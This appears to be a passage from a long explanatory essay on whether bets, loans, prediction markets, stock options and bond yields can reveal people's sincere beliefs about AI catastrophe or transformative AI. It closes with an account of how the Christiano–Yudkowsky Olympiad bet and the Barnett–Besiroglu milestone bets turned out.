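1/(y + b) = (1 − p)F / (y − Fb).

Solving for b gives

b = y × (1 − (1 − p)F) / ((2 − p)F).

If the result is negative, the person should not borrow at all. The table compares an F of 1.2, a real interest rate of just under 5%, with an F of 2, roughly what Colbourn agreed to pay.

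| Chance of doom within four years | Yearly borrowing, F = 1.2 | Yearly spending if the world survives, F = 1.2 | Yearly borrowing, F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $900 | $48,900 | none |
| 50% | $11,100 | $36,700 | none |
| 95% | $37,300 | $5,200 | $21,400 |

At 20%, a sincere pessimist would borrow too little for anyone to notice. At 50%, they would borrow about $44,000 over the four years, which friends might notice but few people would call massive. Caplan's remark fits only the last row, where someone who is 95% sure should borrow about $149,000, or three years' salary, and accept living on $5,200 a year if they turn out to be wrong. They would also have to find someone willing to lend that much. A longer repayment period would make the debt easier to bear but add interest.

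The probability in the table is the chance of doom within the four years, which can be far lower than the chance of eventual doom. A pessimist might be 95% sure that AI will eventually kill everyone but give only a 20% chance that it will do so in the next four years. That pessimist belongs in the first row, so their borrowing nothing is very little evidence about their sincerity.

Caplan also assumes that pessimists want to spend the money enjoying themselves, but many would rather use it to prevent the catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who have studied what interest rates imply about AI, suggest that people who think the markets are wrong could borrow cheaply now and fund AI safety work. Colbourn did something close to this, at a much higher interest rate. A better test of sincerity would be whether pessimists give away more than they otherwise would, including borrowed money.

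Even if many people borrowed heavily, it would be hard to know why. iter.ca uses "doom" to cover both the end of the world and a utopia so rich that nobody cares about being repaid, because money is useless in both. An enthusiast who expects AI to make everyone rich by 2030 has nearly as good a reason to borrow as a pessimist who expects it to kill everyone.

### Collateral and conditional gifts

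Colbourn had offered on X for nearly a year to take bets of up to $250,000, on terms that doubled the money in five years, and had found one taker, for about $30. Several people told him they would bet against him, and one would strongly consider betting $1,000 to $10,000 if he backed his promise with a building or another asset that is hard to sell quickly. Mistrust between strangers was probably part of the reason he found so few takers, so collateral seems an obvious fix.

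Using cash as collateral defeats the purpose of the bet, because the pessimist can't spend money that is locked up. Cryptocurrency ties up even more money, since the pessimist must deposit coins worth €40,000 to guarantee a repayment of €20,000 if the price halves. The remaining option is a house, which the pessimist can still live in or rent out.

But securing the bet with a house also involves property law. One forum member advised Colbourn and Grilo that a court might see such a bet as an ordinary mortgage loan, since everyone already assumes that contracts lapse if humanity dies out. Doubling in five years is about 15% a year, which might break rules against excessive interest or the rules for mortgage lenders. In many places, the creditor would also struggle to force a sale and might have to wait until the owner sold. A bet secured by a house therefore looks even more like the loan Sumner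 described, and a homeowner with a steady income could probably get a cheaper one from a bank.

Another legal problem is that a court may refuse to enforce a wager. The conditional gift deed of March 2025 is meant to avoid this by replacing the wager with two gifts, an immediate one to PauseAI US and Colbourn's promised instalments. The template came from Tyrone-Jay Barugh, and bruce used it because it was the easiest option, not because it was the most likely to stand up in court.

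Under the new legal form, Colbourn pays about 21% a year after inflation if he makes both payments. That is almost exactly the rate of his bet with Grilo, even though he repays one and a half times the original sum instead of double. bruce wrote that people who shared Colbourn's view of AI might treat the arrangement as a way of raising money. Nick Laing, who offered to do the same with $2,500, preferred to think of it as a trade of donations.

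The deed still differs slightly from a loan, because Colbourn owes nothing unless more than a billion people are alive. A bank that survived a catastrophe could demand repayment however few people were left.

bruce also suggested setting the repayment in shares, for example in units of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, instead of in dollars. This would largely separate the interest from the odds. Suppose the optimist gives the value of 100 units now and receives the value of 150 later if the world survives. If shares double in the meantime, the repayment doubles too, so the optimist no longer loses by having sold shares to make the bet. The premium of 50 units is then the price of the odds. A pessimist who would otherwise have kept the money in the same index breaks even at a probability of one third, whatever the interest rate. They could still do better by borrowing from a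 bank if they expected shares to do well.

### Payments that depend on more than survival

The loan objection applies in full only if the pessimist avoids paying in exactly the cases where no debts get paid at all. If the payment also depends on something that could go either way while people are still alive, a loan can't substitute for the bet.

One proposal is for pessimists to bet that governments will adopt policies that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on new data centres before 2030 or a serious agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI. A pessimist would then win money if the policy passes, when they expect to live to use it, and lose money if it fails, when they would probably not have long to spend it.

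Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 10% chance. They think the world has an 80% chance of surviving with one and a 40% chance without, and they would use their stake from savings set aside for the years after the danger. A contract pays $1 if the moratorium passes and costs c dollars. Counting only the worlds that survive, the pessimist gains from buying if

0.10 × 0.80 × (1 − c) > 0.90 × 0.40 × c,

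which holds for any price below about 18 cents. Someone who gives the moratorium the same chance, but thinks it would make no difference to survival, should pay at most 10 cents. The pessimist can therefore find partners who have no opinion about doom, and if they trade on a market that holds both stakes, nobody has to trust anyone's promise.

This may make sense financially, but it is a poor test of belief. An observer who sees the pessimist pay 15 cents can't tell whether the pessimist expects the moratorium to save the world or just thinks it is more likely to pass. If many pessimists bought for the first reason, the price would also become a worse forecast of the policy.

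The value of the winnings is uncertain too. A very successful policy might lead to safe AI and such abundance that money would hardly matter. A pessimist who wants to spend the winnings on reducing the risk would need them most if the policy only partly solved the problem. Until the result is known, the pessimist can't spend the stake on campaigning for the policy. A $100 bet on a moratorium also gives the other bettor a $100 incentive to oppose it.

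Another approach keeps the prepayment but makes repayment depend on what AI can do. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a bet in which Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately. If AI could not automate the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031, Greenblatt would pay back $75,000. They would judge the result from tests of public systems or credible reports from inside AI companies, with the job defined as it was in 2025. Greenblatt chose this event because he wanted one that would come while people could still intervene.

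Unlike the earlier bets, his offer priced interest and odds separately:

$50,000 × (1 + 1/5) × 1.045^5.5 ≈ $76,400,

which he rounded down to $75,000. The last factor is interest at 4.5% for five and a half years, which alone would bring the debt to about $63,700. The extra fifth is what Greenblatt would lose by being wrong, at odds of 5:1. His break-even probability was therefore about 17% before rounding and 15% after. No bank sells a loan that the borrower can keep if AI learns to do an engineer's job, so Greenblatt could not have got the same deal elsewhere.

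Grilo objected to the interest rate. He thought shares might return about 10% a year over the period, which would turn his $50,000 into about $84,500 if he didn't bet, more than he would receive by winning. He turned the offer down, mainly because $50,000 was a large part of his savings. His own limit was $10,000, which Greenblatt thought might be too little to justify the work of agreeing on the terms. They also disagreed less about the event than the offer implied. Grilo already expected AI to automate most software engineering by 2031, but he doubted that this would lead to explosive growth.

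## Do market prices contain a forecast of AI's outcome?

Grilo and Greenblatt could not agree on an interest rate or a stake. In a prediction market nobody has to negotiate, because anyone can trade at the posted price against strangers who have already deposited their money. Many people read that price as a forecast. This is roughly right for an election, but in a market on AI doom, two distortions push the price in opposite directions and make it almost meaningless.

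### A contract that cannot pay

Suppose an exchange offers a contract on human extinction within four years. It sells "yes" and "no" shares in pairs for $1 and pays $1 for each winning share at the end. A "yes" share is worthless if humanity survives, and if humanity dies out, nobody is left to collect. Someone who plans to keep a "yes" share to the end should therefore pay nothing for it, even if they are 90% sure of extinction. The only financial reason to buy one is the hope of reselling it at a higher price.

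The other distortion comes from interest. A "no" share pays its dollar only after four years. If safe bonds yield 4% a year, a dollar in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or 85.5 cents, today. Even someone who is certain of survival won't pay more than that for "no", because a bond would be the better investment. Since the two shares together cost $1, "yes" can trade at up to 14.5 cents before that person has any reason to bet against it. At an interest rate r and a length of T years, the ceiling for an impossible event is

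1 − 1/(1 + r)^T.

| Length of contract | Ceiling at 2% interest | Ceiling at 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 years | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| 10 years | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 77% | 95% |

An exchange can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on deposits. If it doesn't, the price on an event in 2100 may be high only because nobody wants to lock up money for 74 years.

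Pessimists and optimists would both pay at most 85.5 cents for a "no" share. The share and a bond are both useful only if humanity survives, so even someone who expects extinction prefers the bond above that price. A four-year extinction contract can therefore trade anywhere between zero and 14.5 cents, whether its traders all expect extinction or all think it impossible.

Polymarket, a real-money exchange, has offered a contract with a similar problem. Traders placed about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, most of it on "no". Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that betting on "no" earned 5.5% a year. At that rate, a "no" share held all year would have cost about 94.8 cents, and a "yes" share about 5.2 cents.

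If traders could have earned 4% elsewhere, interest accounts for up to 3.8 of the 5.2 cents that a "yes" share cost, so the price doesn't imply that traders saw a 5% chance of the Second Coming. Sincere believers may account for some of the rest, and so may the risk that the exchange would fail or settle the contract wrongly. Some buyers of "yes" may have been betting that other traders would need cash before the end of the year and sell their "no" shares cheaply.

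Sites that don't use real money also can't reward a correct forecast of extinction. Manifold's traders bet play money and Metaculus scores its users' forecasts, but nobody would be alive to use the winnings or receive the score. A user who cares only about their balance or score should therefore bet against extinction, or enter a number close to zero, whatever they believe. Many users probably answer honestly anyway, but then the forecast depends on their honesty rather than on an incentive. Chow and colleagues warn more generally that the usual argument for trusting financial markets doesn't apply to these two sites, because nobody loses real money by leaving a price wrong.

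### Survivable disasters and places in a refuge

An exchange could instead offer a contract on a disaster that leaves many people alive, such as an AI accident that kills a million. The winners could collect, but the contract would raise legal and moral objections. Since 2010, US law has let the federal regulator of futures markets ban contracts on war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2003 the Defense Department dropped the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for forecasts about the Middle East that Hanson had helped design, a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. Critics of such markets object to people profiting from deaths, and fear that somebody might cause deaths to profit. An extinction contract doesn't create that incentive, because nobody would be alive to collect.

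Hanson has proposed trading tickets that would each admit the holder to a well-stocked refuge during a particular period. People who expected a disaster in that period would pay more for a ticket. Because the ticket would be valuable during the disaster itself, they would not need anybody to pay them afterwards.

The price of a refuge ticket depends on both the risk of catastrophe and how well the refuge would work. Suppose a buyer values survival at $5 million and thinks the refuge would save them in half of all catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe during the period is 0.2%, the ticket is worth 0.002 × 0.5 × $5 million = $5,000 to them. If they think the refuge would save them in only 1% of catastrophes, it is worth $100. This is a serious problem for measuring AI risk, because the pessimists who worry most about a hostile superintelligence expect it to find any shelter. They would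 pay almost nothing for a ticket, just as someone who saw no danger would. Refuge tickets are probably better suited to measuring the risk of pandemics or nuclear war.

### Cowen's challenge to the pessimists

Tyler Cowen thinks that people who fear AI should use existing financial markets. He has repeatedly asked them why they are not "short the market". Shorting a share means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less later. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested the less risky method of spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far out of the money. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a set date, and it is far out of the money when that price is far below today's. Such an option is cheap and pays only in a crash. The buyer can lose no more than the option's cost, so a pessimist who turned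 out to be wrong could treat that loss as the price of insurance they didn't need.

Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who had explained why he wasn't shorting the market. Shorting would lose money if AI boosts the economy enormously, which is Chivers's median expectation, and would be pointless if AI kills everyone, which he thinks is less likely. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios include periods of great alarm, when the holder of a put option could sell it at a profit well before everyone died.

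Whether the puts are worth buying depends on the probability of such a stage. If they return 30 times their cost in a crash, the buyer breaks even when the chance of a crash is 1 in 30 each year, or 3.3%. Suppose a pessimist sees a 20% chance of doom in the next ten years and thinks half of those scenarios include a crash that leaves time to collect. That is a 10% chance over ten years, or about 1% a year, so each dollar spent on puts returns 30 cents on average. Someone who saw a 50% chance of such a crash over the same period would expect about $2 for each dollar. The pessimist can turn Cowen down and still be sincere about the 20%, but a refusal is harder to explain from someone who expects to double their money.

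Insurance can be worth buying even at an average loss because it pays when the buyer most needs the money, but this reasoning applies less clearly to a bet that the market will crash before an AI catastrophe. A pessimist who won such a bet with a few months to live would have little time to spend the money, although they could try to use it to prevent the disaster. The market also may not crash before a catastrophe, because AI companies could be extremely profitable until they lost control of their systems.

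The political commentator Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, observed that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They suggested buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, and some recommended call options on stock indexes, which pay if the market rises sharply. These people expect AI to transform the economy and see some chance that it will kill everyone, but only the first belief helps them choose investments. Yglesias argued that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

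Cowen doesn't accept profits from owning shares as evidence that someone believes in doom. He calls long positions "easy bets", because their owners earn normal returns even if they are completely wrong about AI. He is right that Nvidia's investors profited by expecting AI to be powerful, not by expecting it to be deadly. But Yglesias's point weakens Cowen's challenge, because someone who expects AI to succeed first and kill people later would usually lose money by betting that prices will fall.

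The blog Strange Loop Canon at first doubts pessimists' excuses for not trading on their views, but ends up accepting one. It argues that a pessimist who makes no trade must believe both that they are right and that they won't convince other investors in time, because if others came round, prices would move and the early pessimist would profit. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe with no visible warning can consistently believe both, and has no trade available. A pessimist who expects a slower disaster can trade, but might run out of money while waiting. With a few million dollars, they could ask a bank to design a special product, which the blog suggests calling an "AI Collapse Linked Note", though it would be complicated and expensive.

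Stock prices are therefore a poor place to look for a forecast of doom. They are also an unclear signal of a boom, because faster growth raises future profits but can also raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today.

### Why both doom and boom should raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates instead. A pessimist can influence these rates just by saving less now, without needing to collect anything after the end of the world.

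Consider someone who can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. Lending brings back 1 + r dollars, but the lender values them less than the same number of dollars today. People are impatient, which reduces the value by a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ is called the rate of time preference. Humanity may go extinct during the year, with probability x, and the money would then be useless. If nobody dies but everyone's income grows by a fraction g, an extra dollar matters less because people are richer. How much less depends on a number σ. At σ = 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of their next dollar. The person is indifferent between spending and lending if

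(1 + r)(1 − x) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ.

For small values this is approximately

r = ρ + x + σg.

If the rate were lower than this, people would want to borrow and spend, and too few would want to lend, so the rate would rise until lending became attractive again. The table shows the results for a time preference of 1% and σ = 1.

| What people expect | Extinction risk per year | Growth per year | Real interest rate |
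|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Boom | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| Doom | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Some of each | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6% |

A rise in the rate from 3% to 6% shows that people have become less willing to save, but any of the last three rows could be the reason. Both sides of the argument about AI could therefore cite the rise as support.

If people expected explosive growth or a high risk of extinction, real interest rates would be very high. Chow and colleagues calculate that an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. If people saw a 50% chance of extinction next year and expected no growth, an otherwise patient lender would demand 100% interest, because the lender would have only a 50% chance of being alive to be repaid. In the data Chow and colleagues use, real rates have never gone above 5%.

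Moderate pessimism is much harder to detect in bond prices. The median worrier in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.3% a year, so long-term rates would rise by only 0.3 percentage points even if every investor agreed. Colbourn's near-even chance of extinction by the end of 2027 would add about 20 points to the rate on a loan of the same length. Bond prices can therefore rule out the idea that most investors agree with Colbourn, but they would be almost the same whether investors shared the median worrier's view or were sceptics.

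### What the rates of 2022 implied

Chow and colleagues put published AI forecasts into a version of this model to get a forecast out of actual rates. They took the yearly chance of transformative AI from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, starting at 2% and rising to 4% after 2036. They assumed that if the technology arrived, there would be a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year. Without it, growth would stay at 1.8%.

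The model predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Shorter timelines made the mismatch worse:

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
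| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and probably did not expect it within 30. Later in 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* made a similar argument in an appendix on investors, which predicts high interest rates before either a good or a bad outcome.

Interest rates in 2022 were strong evidence against a general belief in AI by 2027, but only weak evidence against a 20% chance by 2043. Even with no AI, the model's rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the actual rate, which is slightly more than the whole effect of a 20% chance by 2043. Chow and colleagues attribute this error to known simplifications, such as ignoring precautionary saving, and say that only the differences between scenarios matter.

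In the model, too, you can't tell from the interest rate whether investors expect AI to turn out well or badly. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that AI would be fatal from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### Does the theory fit past data?

The argument requires real rates to have followed expected growth in the past. Economists disagree about whether they have, partly because most bonds are not protected against inflation, so researchers have to guess how much inflation buyers expected. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. It finds that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates preceded higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years, but the American data begin in 1999 and so contain only about two separate decades.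 The paper also uses a larger sample, surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and finds that real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth. Other economists, mostly working with short-term rates or cruder estimates of inflation, have found a weak or even negative relationship.

The evidence for the extinction term is indirect. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that individuals invest less if they expect to die sooner, but Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how a national interest rate responds to a danger that everyone shares.

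In theory, expected growth may also fail to raise real interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings new and better products as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for ageing in 2040 might save more now to afford it, so real rates could fall as AGI approached. Rates also might not rise if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', because a boom that enriched everybody equally would give nobody a reason to save less. In both cases, expecting doom would still raise rates.

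Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save as a precaution against bad outcomes. In the simplest version of the model, the formula becomes

r = ρ + x + σg − ½σ²v,

where v is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely it might differ from the average. Take the boom in the table, with 5% growth and σ = 1, and suppose people are so unsure of it that the standard deviation is 24.5 percentage points. The variance is then 0.06, and the rate is 1% + 5% − 3% = 3%, the same as for business as usual. A market that expected a boom but was very unsure of it could look as if it had never heard of AI.

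### Bond yields around new AI models

Interest rates depend on much besides AI, including central banks, wars and ageing populations, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how bond yields change when investors learn something about AI. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The first version of the study covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), a summary by the same two economists, reported that long-term yields typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points (ten basis points) after a release. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with a flat "No".

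The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and repeated the measurement with 30 days. They also drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large.

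They also labelled each release "faster" if the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around that release, and "slower" if it moved further away. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds.

| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
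| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 |

Yields fell around the "faster" releases and showed no clear change around the "slower" ones. A more demanding test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data in time, gives a p-value of 0.030 for the "faster" group in the shorter window and 0.120 in the longer one. Yields still fall if any three releases are left out, though the fall is sometimes no longer statistically significant. The fall is probably real, but 30 events in three years are too few to measure its size precisely.

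Yields fell after the average release, whereas the simple theory predicts that they should rise if faster progress makes people expect a boom or doom. Under the formula, the fall would imply either that expected growth dropped by 0.049 percentage points a year or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning doom or an abundance in which money no longer matters, dropped by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because Andrews and Farboodi set σ at 2. As before, we can't tell from the change in yields alone which expectation changed.

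The paper narrows down the possible explanations by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same day. Both become worthless if humanity is extinct by then, so a change in the risk of extinction should move their prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change at long maturities, so investors can't have been responding only to a lower chance of extinction or of abundance.

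Adding up the effects of all 30 releases would mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 percentage points, which is possible only if that estimate started at 2.93% or more. But the 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so impatience, growth and caution together would have had to contribute less than minus 1.3%. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the implied changes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

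Several economists have since offered explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields:

- **Unequal gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of those who hold safe bonds, and the second group would then save more. Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind in 2026. Maresca (2025) had presented a different model a year earlier, in which the expectation of transformative AI pushes interest rates up.
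- **Saving by the rich.** Ricardo Caballero argues that gains from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households. They save a large part of their wealth, which increases the supply of money to lend.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth brings in more tax without raising public spending much. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. If investors fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 70 basis points.

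The last explanation is the easiest to test. If American debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. They couldn't tell from their data which of the other explanations was right. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

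Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Marginal Revolution's "No" is almost the opposite conclusion, though it also starts from a fall in yields. The "No" holds only if the simple model is right, while Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 conclusion requires only that the releases caused the fall. A sceptic can still find it strange that 30 releases moved government bonds when the same method showed little lasting effect on Nvidia's share price.

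### Who would correct a wrong price?

A market price is a good forecast only if people who know better can profit by correcting it. Chow and colleagues estimated that the possible profit in bonds was large. For each percentage point that interest rates rise, a bond loses a percentage of its value roughly equal to its "duration". If real rates rose by three points, a fund of long-term bonds with a duration of 20 would lose about 60% of its value, and somebody who had shorted $100,000 of it would make $60,000. Across all long-dated US government debt, they estimated the possible gain at $1 trillion, and they doubted that professional investors would overlook so much money.

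Investors may leave it there because of what economists call limits to arbitrage. Suppose the trader who shorted $100,000 of bonds has $15,000 in reserve, and rates fall by one point before they rise by three. The trader is soon down $20,000, so the broker closes the position before the forecast comes true. Even AI specialists can lose heavily in a short time. According to Cowen, the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

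Strong views on AI also affect bond prices less when few people hold them. Private investors owned about $17 trillion of US government debt when Chow and colleagues made their estimate. If people with such views had $17 billion between them, they could short bonds worth a thousandth of that debt, which would barely affect the price. The long-term rate mostly reflects the opinions of pension funds, banks and foreign governments, many of which may never have considered what AI could do by 2050.

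Investment by technology companies gives a different picture from bonds. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. Unless profits grow to match, these firms risk bankruptcy. Wachter and Wachter infer that the spending implies high but very uncertain expected growth for the whole economy, and the uncertainty could help explain why interest rates have not risen as well. The managers who decide on this spending know more about AI than most bond investors do, but they also have more reason to be enthusiastic about it.

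This spending provides no information about doom, because a company that expects to earn a fortune from AI will build the same data centres whether or not it fears what comes afterwards. Bond traders who fear doom can profit from a rise in interest rates only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to trade. If the catastrophe comes without warning, interest rates stay too low until the last day, and traders who foresaw it earn nothing from their foresight.

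## How have bets on what AI can do turned out?

Two people who disagree about the long-run outcome of AI can make a milestone bet, which is a bet on an event that should come before that outcome. They might bet on whether AI will win a mathematics medal or get an A in an economics exam by a certain year. Others can check the result, and the winner can collect while money is still worth having, without waiting for other investors to become alarmed.

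Finding a milestone that the two sides disagree about can be surprisingly hard. In November 2021 Yudkowsky debated the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a slower and smoother transition to powerful AI. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fit Christiano's view of the future better than his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect that either, at least not until after humanity had faced the danger from AI. He also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". They eventually bet on a mathematics competition for schools.

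### An Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students try to solve six problems. Early in 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky about the contest in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limits. They staked only their credibility, though both would have expected to profit from a bet at any odds between about 6:1 and 11:1 against.

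Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed at first about whether OpenAI's result met the terms. A prediction market on the question later resolved to "yes", and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

The medals were less impressive than they sound, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from that year's American olympiad, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Both models failed the remaining problem, which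 Chen rated 50, a rating he has given to only two others since 2000. The contest therefore showed that AI's ability lay somewhere between medium and extremely hard problems, which was already known. Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, since each had a single attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

In a normal year, with two hard problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won even though AI was no weaker. He wrote under his own post that one contest in four was fairly likely to have easy problems, and that this possibility accounted for most of his 8%. Bad luck is therefore only a partial excuse, because he had allowed for it and still gave too low a number. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number 6, but Yudkowsky didn't bet on that. Number 6 was the problem both models failed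 in 2025.

Another reader, who had been on the jury of a harder Romanian contest, had warned that a specialised program might win gold. Some Olympiads contain two geometry problems and several equations that a computer can solve by brute force, so a program could earn most of the points without being able to reason about anything else. Instead, general language models won the medals and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so the result is better evidence of broad ability than that reader had feared it would be.

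Christiano thought losing should make him expect powerful AI sooner. But he also called the bet "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on the deep facts about intelligence. When the market paid out, one reader said they had lost track of what the original disagreement was.

### Seven milestones for short timelines

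In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this greatly overstated. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu listed seven achievements and offered to bet that no more than one of them would happen by a set date:

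- AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems for schools, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt.
- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion.
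- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed, without breaking any.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. The last column of the table shows how likely two or more of the achievements had to be for the taker to break even.

| Deadline | Barnett and Besiroglu's stake | Taker | Taker's stake | Taker's break-even |
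|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | $500 | Tomás B. | $500 | 50% |
| 1 January 2030 | $500 | Nathan Helm-Burger | $1,500 | 75% |

Several readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the claim it was meant to answer, because someone who saw a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years could consistently turn down both bets. The milestones also didn't entirely solve the problem of collecting winnings before a catastrophe. One reader complained that a pessimist would tie up money for eight years to earn 33%, less than an index fund might return, and might not live to spend the winnings.

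Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet. At 3:1 odds in his favour, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. With a 40% chance, for example, he would have expected to gain 0.40 × $1,500 − 0.60 × $500 = $300. Losing the bet therefore doesn't prove that his forecast was bad. But when a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH a few months later, he lowered his estimated chances of winning to 50% for the first bet and 25% for the second, exactly his break-even points.

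Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December, still well before either deadline. Barnett thought he hadn't lost yet but very probably would, and that winning on a technicality would be uninteresting. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for instance, but the terms required more than 80% in each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The Olympiad gold, another of the seven milestones, came more than two years after he conceded.

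In a retrospective, Barnett criticized himself and stood by only one of the seven milestones, the robot that washes dishes. He had taken other people's word that MATH was difficult. When he finally downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80% of them needed only routine methods. The earlier record of 6.9% had made the test look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model. On APPS, a program could pass all the tests and still be wrong. The spending milestone required only that spending keep doubling every six months for another three and a half years.

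Barnett did not accept that he had been wrong about AGI to the same degree. One reader argued that he should now believe the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. For a system that did very well in college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transformed human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047, which was still 22 years after his date for the exams.

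The gap arises because Barnett and Besiroglu picked tasks that should be trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system a few steps short of one. If AI had still been failing at nearly all of them in 2026, that would have been good evidence that AGI was not close. But AI could succeed at them without being anywhere near AGI, so the bet could provide much stronger evidence against short timelines than for them.

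The person who gave the original warning disputed even the first half of this reasoning, replying that an AI could become extremely good at writing software, and therefore dangerous, while self-driving cars still failed. On that view, two of the seven milestones might not happen before the catastrophe.

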